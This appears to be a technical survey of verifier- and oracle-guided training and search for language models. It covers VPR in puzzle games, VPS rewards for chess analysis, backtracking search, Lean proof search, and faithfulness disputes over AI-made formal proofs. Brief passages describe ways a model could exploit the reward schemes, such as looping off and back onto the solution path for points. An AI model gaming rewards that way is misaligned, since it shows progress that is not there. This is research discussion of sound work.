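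- +1 if the oracle prefers the action, or rates it equal to the one it prefers
- 0 if the action is legal but not preferred
- −1 if the action is illegal or unreadable

A separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, was trained on each of three games. The third was Minesweeper, in which the player uncovers the safe cells of a board with hidden mines. Each uncovered number is the count of mines in the neighbouring cells.

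| Game | How the oracle works | Actions that score +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 7 × 7 with three boxes | Searches all sequences of moves, shortest first | Any move that begins a shortest solution |
| Sudoku, 40 blank cells | Combines the unique solution with the rules | The correct digit for a cell with only one possible digit or, if there is no such cell, for a cell with the fewest possible digits |
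| Minesweeper, 5 × 5 with five mines | Counts the mine layouts that fit the visible numbers | Uncovering a cell that must be safe or flagging one that must be a mine or, if neither is possible, uncovering the cell least likely to be a mine |

In Minesweeper, if four layouts fit the numbers and one of them has a mine in a certain cell, the oracle calculates the risk there as 25 per cent. It doesn't use the real layout, so a guess that scores +1 can still hit a mine.

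The scale gives the same score to actions with very different consequences. In Sokoban, pushing a box into a corner where it can never reach a goal is legal, so it scores 0, the same as a harmless step in the wrong direction. Uncovering a Minesweeper cell that must be a mine also scores 0. Sudoku is stricter, since any wrong digit scores −1 even if it breaks no visible rule, but an unreadable answer also scores −1. *CAST* (2026) compares the solver's value for the position before and after each move, which could distinguish a push that makes the puzzle unsolvable from a harmless detour if the solver gives unsolvable positions a low enough value.

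During training, the model is given the current board and writes four responses, each with some reasoning and one action. The oracle scores only the actions, so nothing checks the reasoning. The system then plays one of the highest-scoring actions, chosen at random, and repeats the process from the new position. All four responses contribute to training unless their scores are equal. Each response's advantage is its score minus the average of the four, rescaled across the whole batch.

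The guided choice takes the model to positions it would rarely reach alone. If the model picks a preferred action 30 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of four responses does so is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. If these chances stayed the same throughout a game, ten preferred actions in a row would happen in about one game in 170,000 without the guided choice and about one in 16 with it.

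The merged scores matter more when none of the four actions is preferred. If the scores are 0, 0, 0 and −1, the average is −0.25, and each legal action gets an advantage of +0.25 before rescaling. If one of those actions is a push that ruins the puzzle, training makes that push more likely. The system may also play it, and then no later move can score +1.

VPR credits each response only for its own action, with no share of later scores and no bonus for winning. If the scores were instead added up over a Sokoban game, a model could keep gaining reward by repeatedly stepping away from the shortest path for 0 and back for +1. Yuan and colleagues don't claim the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

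### How well the oracle scores worked

The comparison included GRPO with outcome rewards and VinePPO, Kazemnejad and colleagues' method, which here estimated the value of each position from three sampled continuations. The table gives the percentage of games solved, with standard deviations:

| Method | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5.2 ± 3.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.2 ± 0.4 |
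| GRPO | 12.2 ± 1.1 | 29.0 ± 3.5 | 4.2 ± 1.3 |
| VinePPO | 6.8 ± 1.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 3.0 ± 2.2 |
| VPR | 28.4 ± 2.8 | 80.6 ± 4.2 | 32.6 ± 5.0 |
| The oracle itself | 100 | 100 | 78.6 ± 3.8 |

The untrained model's score suggests that the continuations almost never succeed, which would explain why VinePPO fails on Sudoku. VinePPO would then have the same problem as a very weak prover. The Sudoku oracle can distinguish a good digit from a bad one even if the model has never finished a puzzle.

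These differences are large, but the comparison has limits. VPR and GRPO each generated 256 responses for the first move of every update, but the experiment didn't match their totals over whole games. The standard deviations come from five test runs of 100 games with the same trained model, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if each model were trained again.

The oracles added little time to training. The Sokoban search took about 98 milliseconds per move and added about 1.1 seconds to each update, while the other two oracles added a few milliseconds.

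Further tests on Sokoban suggest that VPR's scores contributed more than the way it samples and compares responses. A simpler version with the same scores, but without the groups of four, solved 22.6 per cent of games. Adding the groups and the guided choice raised this to 28.4 per cent, although the test doesn't show which change helped. Unreliable scores removed most of VPR's lead over GRPO. The full method solved only 14.6 per cent of games when the +1 and 0 labels of 20 per cent of legal actions were randomly swapped. With 40 per cent swapped, it solved 16.8 per cent, a difference well within the spread between test runs.

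### Checking what a model writes about a chess position

VPR does not check the model's written reasoning. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) reward that reasoning as well as the chosen move. They call the method *verifiable process supervision* (VPS) and test it mainly on chess.

They first fine-tuned models on 10,000 synthetic analyses in a fixed format, which lets a program extract claims by their position in the text. Each analysis considers three possible moves and makes specific claims about them, such as "It captures the pawn on f4", followed by a likely continuation and the chance of winning. The program uses the rules of chess to verify whether a move captures a piece or gives check, and it compares the continuation and the chance of winning with the output of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. This comparison is exact, but the engine's figures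 are estimates.

The total reward is a sum:

R = format reward + move reward + λ × reasoning reward

The move reward is a small network's estimate of the chance of winning after the chosen move, so it measures progress in the game. The reasoning reward is a weighted average of scores for seven kinds of claim, including the claim that the chosen move has the highest win rate in the model's own analysis. A stated win rate off by about 5 percentage points earns half credit, and one off by 10 earns none.

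Because the reasoning reward is an average, writing more true sentences doesn't raise it. But with λ = 1, good analysis can compensate for a poor move. Leaving aside the format reward, a perfect analysis of three weak moves that picks one with a 30 per cent chance of winning earns 1.3, while a move with a 90 per cent chance earns 1.2 if its reasoning scores 0.3. The trained models don't seem to have exploited this. Qwen3-8B considered 44.1 per cent of the engine's top moves in its analysis after training with VPS, compared with 30.2 per cent after training with the move reward alone.

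The weights adapt to what the model finds difficult. If μ_k is the recent average reward for claims of type k, the weight is proportional to

exp((1 − μ_k) / T)

with a minimum so that no type is ignored. With T = 1, a type averaging 0.1 gets about 2.2 times the weight of one averaging 0.9. Models learned to recognise checks within about 50 training steps, and the weight on those claims fell from 0.14 to 0.05. Predicting the continuation ended with the highest weight, 0.24, although its average reward stayed below 0.05. Adaptive weights made little difference after fine-tuning on 10,000 positions. After fine-tuning on a million, they reduced the error in stated win rates from 22.0 to 18.7 points.

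The table compares models after fine-tuning alone, after further training with the move reward, and after further training with VPS:

| Model and training | Best move chosen | Error in stated win rates | Move agrees with the model's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, move reward | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, VPS | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
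| Llama 8B, fine-tuning only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| Llama 8B, move reward | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
| Llama 8B, VPS | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

VPS produced much better analysis and almost the same accuracy. Some of the apparent damage from training on the move reward alone may come from the model leaving out win rates, because a missing win rate counts as an error of 100 points. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the average error reached exactly 100 points, which suggests it had stopped stating win rates altogether.

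The VPS model's analysis also had more influence on its chosen move. When the researchers altered the order of the stated win rates, the VPS model changed its move in 93.6 per cent of positions, compared with 41.5 per cent for the model trained on the move reward.

Results on grade-school word problems were similar. Training a 0.6-billion-parameter model with checks on the arithmetic and on whether the final answer matched the reasoning raised the share of correct arithmetic steps from 65.8 to 90.5 per cent, but the share of correct answers only from 76.0 to 76.3 per cent. This fits with VPS mostly rewarding accurate statements, which improves the trace, whereas VPR helps a model solve more puzzles because its scores favour particular actions.

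### If an oracle can grade progress, why train a model?

A program that can recognise a good action in any position can usually solve the task by itself, as the perfect checker for the knapsack problem can. Yuan and colleagues' oracles solved every Sokoban and Sudoku game in the tests, while the trained models solved 28.4 per cent of the Sokoban games and 80.6 per cent of the Sudoku games, so the oracle is the better choice if the only goal is to solve the puzzles.

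The main reply is that the model may learn something it can use elsewhere. To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems, with or without the three games, and tested it on other tasks, including ALFWorld, which consists of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, where the model must find and buy a suitable product on a simulated website.

| Training | Average of seven reasoning tests | ALFWorld success | WebShop score | WebShop success |
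|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 1.3% | 8.3 | 0.9% |
| Mathematics | 49.3% | 11.6% | 21.8 | 0.5% |
| Mathematics and games with GRPO | 51.3% | 11.0% | 32.8 | 0.6% |
| Mathematics and games with VPR | 52.8% | 16.1% | 42.0 | 1.3% |

VPR raised the average reasoning score by 1.4 percentage points over GRPO trained on the same games, mainly through gains on the 2024 AIME (17.7 to 22.5 per cent) and BBH, a mixed set of reasoning puzzles (54.2 to 58.1). Accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed, and on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro it fell from 58.9 to 57.0 per cent. The gains on ALFWorld and in the WebShop score were larger, but the models still completed very few purchases correctly. The results favour transfer from the games to other tasks, but with one trained model per row and unmatched compute, the small difference in reasoning could be due to chance.

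Another reply is that a grader may have information during training that is unavailable when the model is used, such as a stored Sudoku solution. Yuan and colleagues also tested a less exact version on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, using a larger language model as the grader. It could see the customer's hidden situation, the marking criteria and a reference solution. On test tasks for an airline, the trained model succeeded in 46.4 per cent of attempts, compared with 34.8 per cent for GRPO. On tasks for a shop, the figures were 55.3 and 43.4 per cent. On telephone-company tasks, which were not part of the training, the trained model succeeded in 22.5 per cent of attempts, slightly more than the untrained model's 20.2 per cent.

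Even if training is worthwhile, the model could simply imitate the oracle's actions. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a long tradition of training policies on solutions that a planner has produced or checked. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare VPR with this approach, but they show that when the reward is simplified to 1 or 0, each update begins in the same direction as imitating the preferred actions among those the model sampled. Similarly, "CAST" shows that training on a solver's values is equivalent to teaching the model to copy the solver in the positions the model reaches.

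Reinforcement learning might add practice in choosing the words that lead to an action. A Sokoban solver outputs moves without explanation, so a model that imitates it has no reasoning to copy. VPR instead reinforces whatever reasoning the model wrote before a preferred move. A fair test would give imitation and VPR the same compute and compare how well the resulting models handle tasks outside the games.

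The objection doesn't apply to checkers that only test whether a step is legal. Lean can check a tactic even when no existing program can finish the proof, so developers can use Lean to train models on theorems that no solver can prove. They also need a separate measure of progress, such as AlphaProof's learned estimate.

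## Using both signals to search for an answer

Training changes which steps a model tends to generate, but even a trained model generates some that are wrong or useless. A system can also use the two signals while solving a problem, by generating several possible steps and choosing which to keep.

### What each signal adds to a search

Suppose that 30 per cent of a model's proposed steps are useful, 60 per cent are correct but useless, and 10 per cent are wrong. A solution needs 30 useful steps, and a single wrong step ruins it.

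Without a checker, the model succeeds only if it proposes 30 useful steps before its first wrong one. Useless but harmless steps don't affect this chance. Of the remaining proposals, 75 per cent (0.3/0.4) are useful, so the model finishes without a wrong step with probability 0.75³⁰, or about 0.0002.

An exact correctness checker removes the wrong steps, so the model always finishes eventually. Only a third of the accepted steps are useful, so the model needs 100 proposals on average, of which 90 are accepted.

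The picture changes if useless steps do harm. Suppose that each one undoes a useful step, or does nothing if there is none to undo. Let h_i be the average number of accepted steps it takes to get from i useful steps to i + 1. At the start, one accepted step in three is useful, so h₀ = 3. Later, two accepted steps in three move the model back, and it then has to regain the lost step before it can advance:

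h_i = 1 + (2/3)(h_{i−1} + h_i), so h_i = 3 + 2h_{i−1}

The values are 3, 9, 21, 45 and so on, roughly doubling each time. The first 30 add up to about 6.4 billion accepted steps, all of them correct.

A perfect progress signal accepts only the useful steps, so it needs 30 accepted steps from about 100 proposals, whether useless steps are harmful or not. If they are harmless, it saves no proposals compared with the correctness checker, but the finished trace is a third as long. If they are harmful, even a poor progress signal helps enormously. The next table adds one to the correctness checker, assuming that it never rejects a useful step:

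| Useless steps that the progress signal rejects | Accepted steps | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 billion | 7.2 billion |
| A quarter | 2.9 million | 3.8 million |
| Half | 930 | 1,550 |
| Three quarters | 87 | 193 |
| All | 30 | 100 |

The turning point comes when the signal rejects half of the useless steps, because useful steps then make up half of what gets through.

No search could use fewer than 100 proposals here. In *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) study algorithms that can return to any state they have seen and draw a new step from it. They prove that an algorithm given the exact number of draws the best search would still need from each state needs to keep only one state at a time. It draws steps from that state until one leads to a better state, moves there and repeats. The explored states form a path with discarded states branching off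 it, like the legs of a caterpillar.

This result requires the ability to backtrack. In one example, each step moves forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise falls into a trap. A 30-step path then takes 60 draws on average with backtracking, while a run without it succeeds about once in a billion times.

Some useless steps are easy to catch without a learned signal. *Reap* discards a tactic if the state that Lean prints afterwards matches one already on the current path. If every useless step undid a useful one, this rule would catch them all and bring the search down to 100 proposals. But the rule compares printed text, so it can miss a `revert` and `intro` pair that changes a name, and it accepts any useless step that leads to a new state.

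### How many proposals each step needs

A search can usually try only a limited number of proposals at each step. Sunkaraneni and colleagues bound its chance of failure when it draws k proposals at a time and must choose one that is progressing-sound, meaning that it keeps the state valid and brings it closer to the end. If each proposal independently has at least a probability p of being progressing-sound, the probability that all k fail to be is at most (1 − p)^k.

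The system also has to recognise a good proposal. It runs a critic m times on each one and discards any that the critic rejects. The critic never rejects a good step, and each run rejects a bad one with probability at least β. A second judge, the comparator, then votes r times on each pair of survivors, preferring a good step to a bad one with probability at least 1/2 + σ. The system takes the proposal that wins the most pairings. Its chance of failing at this step is at most

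(1 − p)^k + k²(1 − β)^m e^(−2rσ²)

The first term covers the case where no good step appears, and the second covers the case where one appears but the system picks a bad one. A run of at most L steps fails with probability at most L times this sum. The steps don't have to be independent, as long as the per-step bound holds in every state the run reaches.

With an exact check for progressing-sound steps, β is 1 and the second term disappears. For a run of 50 steps and a 30 per cent chance of a useful proposal, 20 proposals per step give

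50 × 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.04

so the run fails less than 5 per cent of the time. With 19 proposals, the bound would be 5.7 per cent. Drawing all 20 every time takes 1,000 proposals, but a system that stops at the first accepted one needs only about 167 on average.

Weaker judges can replace the exact check, but they must be called many times. For the same 5 per cent target and 20 proposals per step, a critic that catches half of the bad steps has to examine each proposal 21 times. Without a critic, a comparator that is right 60 per cent of the time needs 725 votes on every pair. The bound is conservative, so fewer calls might be enough in practice. But it also assumes that repeated calls make independent mistakes, and a language model asked the same question 725 times is likely to repeat many of its mistakes.

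A checker that tests only legality never rejects a step for being idle, so drawing more proposals doesn't make the chosen step more likely to be useful. In the 30/60/10 example, 20 proposals contain about six useful steps and 12 idle ones, all of which pass the check. Picking one of the accepted steps at random gives a useful step a third of the time, the same as taking the first accepted proposal. The extra proposals help only when the system has a progress signal to rank them.

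Sunkaraneni and colleagues mainly tested the choice between finished solutions, not long chains of steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0 per cent in a single attempt. Eight attempts included a correct one for 79.0 per cent of tasks, and the critics and comparators raised the solve rate to 76.4 per cent. (No judge can help if the model never proposes a good solution.)

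Giving the comparator more information, in this case access to the code repository, also raised the solve rate on a fixed set of attempts by Qwen3.6-27B, from 67.0 to 69.6 per cent. The highest rate possible with those attempts was 79.2 per cent.

### A rule that combines the signals

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, derive a rule that uses three quantities to choose the next step. The goal is to sample each trace y in proportion to P(y) × V(y), where P(y) is the probability that the model writes y and V(y) is the probability that y is correct. If V is accurate, this gives the same distribution as sampling traces from the model and keeping only the correct ones.

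Both quantities are products over the steps. P(y) multiplies the model's probability for each step, and V(y) multiplies the probability that each step is correct, given that the earlier ones are. To find the weight of a possible next step a, add up P × V for every complete trace that begins with the steps so far and then a. The factors for the earlier steps are the same for every choice of a, so they cancel. This leaves

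P(a) × V(a) × Σ P(rest) × V(rest)

where the sum runs over all ways of continuing after a. The sum is the expected correctness of the rest of the trace, which Fadeeva and colleagues call Q. So

probability of choosing a ∝ P(a) × V(a) × Q(a)

The rule therefore multiplies the model's own preference by a correctness signal and a progress signal.

In the 30/60/10 example with harmless useless steps, the model finishes correctly with probability 0.75^k when k useful steps remain. A useful step has weight 0.3 × 1 × 0.75^(k−1), a useless step has weight 0.6 × 1 × 0.75^k, and a wrong step has weight 0. The rule therefore chooses a useful step only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent with a correctness checker alone. The improvement is small because the rule is designed to reproduce the model's correct traces, most of which contain many useless steps.

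To favour good steps more strongly, the method raises both V and its estimate of Q to a power α, the strength of the guidance. The share of useful steps in the example rises to about 68 per cent at α = 5 and 90 per cent at α = 10. An exact verdict of 0 or 1 stays the same at any power, so with an exact checker α affects only the progress signal.

With an exact checker, multiplying the two signals during search gives every wrong step a weight of 0 and ranks the other steps by Q. Because Q is a probability, no step can have a weight below 0, so the product doesn't favour wrong steps over harmless detours as it did in the earlier training example.

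The system draws one candidate step at a time from the model and accepts it with probability V^α × Q^α. After five rejections, it chooses one of the five candidates, favouring those with higher weights. It builds five traces and takes a majority vote on their final answers. Even at α = 1, all five candidates were rejected at about 46 per cent of steps. This would happen more often on a long task, since every early step has a low chance of leading to a correct finish. At the start of the 30/60/10 example, a candidate's average chance of acceptance is about 0.0002.

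The experiments used learned verifiers, not exact ones. A 7-billion-parameter PRM supplied V. For Q, Fadeeva and colleagues retrained the last four layers of the same model to predict how many of ten sampled continuations would reach the right answer. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common sense and logic, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model writing the solutions:

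| Search method | Correctness only | Future success only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 46.0% | 58.7% | 53.6% |
| Beam search with a majority vote | 57.0% | 60.7% | 60.8% |
| Full method, α = 5 | 61.0% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Full method, α = 10 | 61.8% | 62.4% | 63.1% |

A single unguided answer averaged 47.9 per cent accuracy. Beam search guided by correctness alone did worse, although it generated more than 30 times as much text on MATH. Fadeeva and colleagues point out that idle steps, such as restating the problem, can get high correctness scores. Adding the estimate of future success raised accuracy to 53.6 per cent, but using that estimate alone worked even better.

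In the full method, the two signals together did better than either alone, but at α = 10 the gain over the better single signal was only 0.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 for the combined score. An exact checker might contribute more than the PRM did, since it would exclude every wrong step and never penalise a correct step it could parse.

Searching more widely with a noisy score can reduce accuracy. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) attributes this to choosing the candidate with the highest score, which the scorer tends to have overestimated. For example, suppose every candidate has a true value of 0.5 and the scoring errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best score averages 0.62 among five candidates and 0.75 among 100, though all the candidates are equally good. In Fadeeva and colleagues' tests on science questions, beam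 search by correctness began to get worse at a width of about three. Exact verdicts have no such noise, but a learned progress score still does when the system uses both.

### How small errors grow over a long trace

Errors in a value estimate can also build up from step to step. Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes a random string of the letters a, b and c, where any string without a c is acceptable. A fair sample would contain a and b equally often. Suppose the value estimate is 10 per cent too high whenever the last letter is a. A system that chooses each letter by model probability times estimated value then writes a about 52.4 per cent of the time.

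In a string of 100 letters, that means about 52 a's on average instead of 50, which is well within normal variation. In a string of 10,000 letters, it means about 5,238 instead of 5,000, which is nearly five standard deviations too many, so the system produces almost none of the strings a fair sample would contain. In general, an error of size ε distorts the distribution by an amount that grows like ε√H, where H is the length, until the system's distribution and the fair one hardly overlap.

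Every string in this example is still acceptable, so the distortion matters only if the system needs a fair sample. In Rohatgi and colleagues' second example, quality suffers because the value estimate, though accurate, arrives one step late and can't help choose the current step. A system that only moves forward then does no better than the unguided model, even though the estimate always shows whether the *previous* step was good.

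Suppose that useless steps undo useful ones in the 30/60/10 example, and that the same delay applies, so the progress signal identifies a useless step only after the model has written the next one. A system that never goes back gains nothing from the signal and still needs 6.4 billion accepted steps. If it can erase the last two steps whenever the signal identifies a useless one, it needs about five accepted steps for each useful step it keeps, or about 150 for the whole solution.

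### Repairing errors by going back

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a method called VGB, which treats partial answers as a tree and moves around it at random, either adding a step or going back one. The probability of each move depends on its weight. The weight of a possible next step is the model's probability for that step times the estimated value afterwards. The weight of going back is the estimated value of the current position.

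Suppose the current position has an estimated value of 0.4, and the model is equally likely to write either of two next steps, with estimated values of 0.6 and 0.2. The weights are 0.3 and 0.1 for the two steps and 0.4 for going back, so the walk goes back half the time. If the estimate for the current position were 0.8, twice what it should be, the walk would go back two thirds of the time.

Overestimating a partial answer makes the walk more likely to enter it, but raises the weight on leaving by the same factor. In the long run the two effects cancel, so finished answers appear in the right proportions even if the estimates for partial answers are wrong. This requires exact scores for finished answers. Lean can provide them for proofs, and a test suite can provide them for programs if passing the tests is the goal.

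The repair makes the search slower. When the values are exact, the weights on all the next steps add up to the weight on going back, so the walk is equally likely to move forward or back. Reaching the end of a 30-step answer then takes about 900 moves instead of 30. The formal version also stays where it is on half of its turns. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the number of turns needed to get close to the right distribution grows roughly with the square of the answer's length, provided every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value. Larger errors slow the walk but don't change the distribution it converges to.

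That condition requires an estimate of exactly 0 for any partial answer that has no correct continuation, because its true value is 0 and no positive estimate is within a constant factor of 0. An exact checker can set the estimate to 0 for illegal steps, and a partial test for dead ends, like those for Sokoban, can do the same for some legal ones. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for estimates that are accurate only on average, but the bound on running time then grows with the fifth power of the length.

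One experiment with VGB combines an exact check with a very crude measure of progress. A small Qwen model had to write a 32-token passage without the letter "e". It is easy to check whether a partial text contains an "e", and the usual method excludes any token that would add one. This can force the model into an awkward sentence that it can't finish well. VGB was run with the same check and a fixed assumed chance that each remaining token would avoid the letter, so longer partial texts received higher values. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o-mini preferred VGB's texts to the usual method's for coherence across a wide range of assumed chances.

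With a trained value estimate, results were more mixed. When writing test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than the forward-only method, with an error of 69.8 versus 92.2. The two methods did about equally well on the types of object in the tests and the number of distinct tests.

Later work extends the method beyond text written from left to right. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) lets the walk reveal or hide tokens in any order, so it can start from a finished answer and repair it. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) adapts the method to continuous outputs such as images. Verifier errors slow the search but still don't change the target distribution. When little compute is available, the computation needed to call the verifier can cancel the gains.

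Azarmehr and colleagues prove a result that seems to conflict with this one. If an adversary can change the estimated number of remaining steps by a small percentage, any search may need exponentially many draws. The earlier result instead relies on an estimate of the chance of success. In the 30/60/10 example, that chance falls by a quarter for each further useful step required, so knowing it to within a factor of two gives the number of remaining steps to within about two and a half. A direct estimate of the remaining steps that may be off by 10 per cent can be wrong by 30 steps when 300 remain, which is enough to hide whether any single step helped.

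If the errors are random and independent, a search can average repeated estimates and remain efficient. In experiments with GPT-4, Azarmehr and colleagues kept all earlier states available instead of just the best one, so that one bad estimate couldn't trap the search. On the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four numbers, their method solved 81 per cent of 100 puzzles, compared with 74 per cent for Tree of Thoughts, an earlier search method. It also used about 20 per cent fewer tokens.

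### Searching for proofs in Lean

Systems that search for Lean proofs also keep earlier states so that they can return to them. Many use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which repeatedly walks down a tree of partial proofs, adds new tactics and updates its estimates. Reap adds a tactic to the tree only if Lean runs it successfully, then chooses among the accepted tactics by the score

distance score + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

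AlphaProof computes the distance score from the predicted number of remaining tactics. P is the model's probability for the tactic, N is the number of visits to the current state, n is the number of times the search has tried the tactic from that state, and c sets the weight on exploration.

Suppose c is 1 and one tactic has a probability of 0.6 and a distance score of 0.90. Another has a probability of 0.1, and the search has never tried it, so its distance score is 0. The search tries the first tactic about 94 times before the growing second term makes it try the other. A wrong prediction of distance can therefore delay a good tactic for a long time, but can't exclude it permanently. *IneqAgent* also counts the consecutive attempts to extend each state that have brought no useful progress.

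*VERITAS* combines Lean, which checks every proof, with a learned progress signal from a language model called the Critic. The Critic scores partial proofs and gives a smaller search budget to theorems that seem unlikely to be solved. Without it, the system solved slightly more of the 244 test theorems (213 instead of 212 with Claude Haiku 5.5, and 207 instead of 202 with GPT-6 Luna), but the search cost 41 and 26 per cent more, respectively. The Critic's estimates helped predict which theorems the search would solve. Of the theorems it gave less than a 10 per cent chance, the search solved 2 of 23 with Haiku and 1 of 29 with Luna, compared with 25 of 35 and 35 of 49 of the others.

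Lean's feedback helped the system find proofs as well as check them. When the researchers hid the rejected attempts and their error messages from the model that writes the proofs, the system solved four fewer theorems with Haiku and five fewer with Luna. In the full system, more than 40 per cent of the proofs found during the search continued from steps that Lean had confirmed in a rejected attempt.

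Guidance can help more when the network has had much more training. Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past olympiad problems at different stages of its training. The final version solved about 30 per cent of them with 300 rounds of search per problem, while early versions solved fewer even with far more search. Lean checked the tactics in every version, so the improvement came from the network.

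## Judging what a soundness guarantee delivers

Suppose that a sound checker has accepted every step of a trace and the last step closes the problem. If the trace reasons forwards, as when solving an equation, each line follows from the earlier ones, so the last line follows from the problem. A Lean proof works backwards from the goal. Let G_t be the set of goals still open after tactic t. If the check of that tactic is sound, then

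if the goals in G_t can all be proved together, so can the goals in G_(t−1).

After the last tactic, T, the set of remaining goals G_T is empty. The goals in G_(T−1) are therefore provable, then those in G_(T−2), and so on back to G_0, the original theorem. A legal but fatal use of `generalize` can't lead to a false theorem because it leaves a goal that has no proof, so the set never becomes empty.

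The argument shows that the formal statement follows from the checker's *axioms*, the assumptions it accepts without proof. For the original claim to be true as well, the formal statement has to match the intended claim, the checker and its axioms have to be correct, and somebody has to run the final check on the whole proof. The large machine-checked proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 show how each of these conditions can fail.

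### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean for mathematics, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake does little harm, because a false statement can't be proved in Lean.

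Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who writes x − y ≥ 0 to say that x is at least y has written a statement that is true for all x and y. Lean will correctly accept a one-line proof of it.

Language models now translate many statements into Lean, and some of the translations are unfaithful. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) discusses Lean Workbook, a collection of about 57,000 problems translated by a language model. Lean Workbook's reported accuracy after filtering is 93.5 per cent, and later analyses still found mistranslated statements in it.

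A translation error rate of 6.5 per cent can affect a much larger share of the accepted proofs when the problems are hard. Suppose a system attempts 1,000 translated problems, of which 65 are misstated, and half of those have become trivial. If the system can prove 2 per cent of the faithful statements and all of the trivial ones, it will prove about 19 faithful statements and about 32 trivial ones. More than 60 per cent of its accepted proofs would then be of the wrong statement, even though the checker made no mistake.

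A formal proof can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and about 45 per cent of them came with some Lean code. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI hadn't said that the code covered the main results.

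Reading a formal statement can take a lot of work. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its formal statement means. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

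According to Xena, the proof is the best evidence that this statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably be missing a real one, so the theorem would be false and unprovable. This is a good argument against most slips, but it doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, which would make the theorem easier to prove.

For well-known theorems, a simpler safeguard is to check that the proved statement matches one already in a library. Anthropic used its model Claude to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is about 13 million lines long. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, a *comparator*, a program that compares statements, confirmed that the theorem matched the version already in Mathlib. People therefore only have to trust Mathlib's short statement, however long the proof is.

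### Two disputes over what Lean had confirmed

OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match, according to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two proofs. In that case the theorem is proved, but Lean hasn't checked the paper's argument, so a reader who finds a gap in it can't assume that the Lean proof fills it.

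The other dispute concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved the theory exists in the mathematical sense, which is part of another Millennium Prize problem. Five outside physicists examined the Lean statement and concluded in November that it matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the problem, called the proof a very important milestone.

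*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, objects that the model proved only "weak existence", which the official problem description doesn't accept as a solution unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. The post questions whether the announcement describes the theorem accurately, which only people who know the subject can settle. It doesn't dispute the result of Lean's check.

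### Auditing a checker against the claim

When developers write a new checker for each problem, the checker's code becomes part of the formal statement. This applies to 50 olympiad problems in *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) that require an explicit construction, such as a colouring or a tiling. A model submits the construction in a fixed format, and a Python program accepts or rejects it.

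One problem they discuss, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid, without overlaps, so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2,112. A program that checks a proposed arrangement has to test for overlaps, count the uncovered squares in each row and column, and count the tiles.

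The ComBench team builds and audits its checkers in stages:

1. Experts specify what object the model should construct and supply a correct example. A language model drafts the instructions, and people check that they preserve the meaning of the original problem.
2. A language model writes the checking program. An audit, also assisted by a language model, then compares the original problem, the instructions, the example and the code. If they disagree, it identifies whether the fault lies in the specification or in the program.
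3. The program has to accept the correct example, submitted in the same way as a model's answer. A person then inspects whether the program is strict enough and covers all the conditions.

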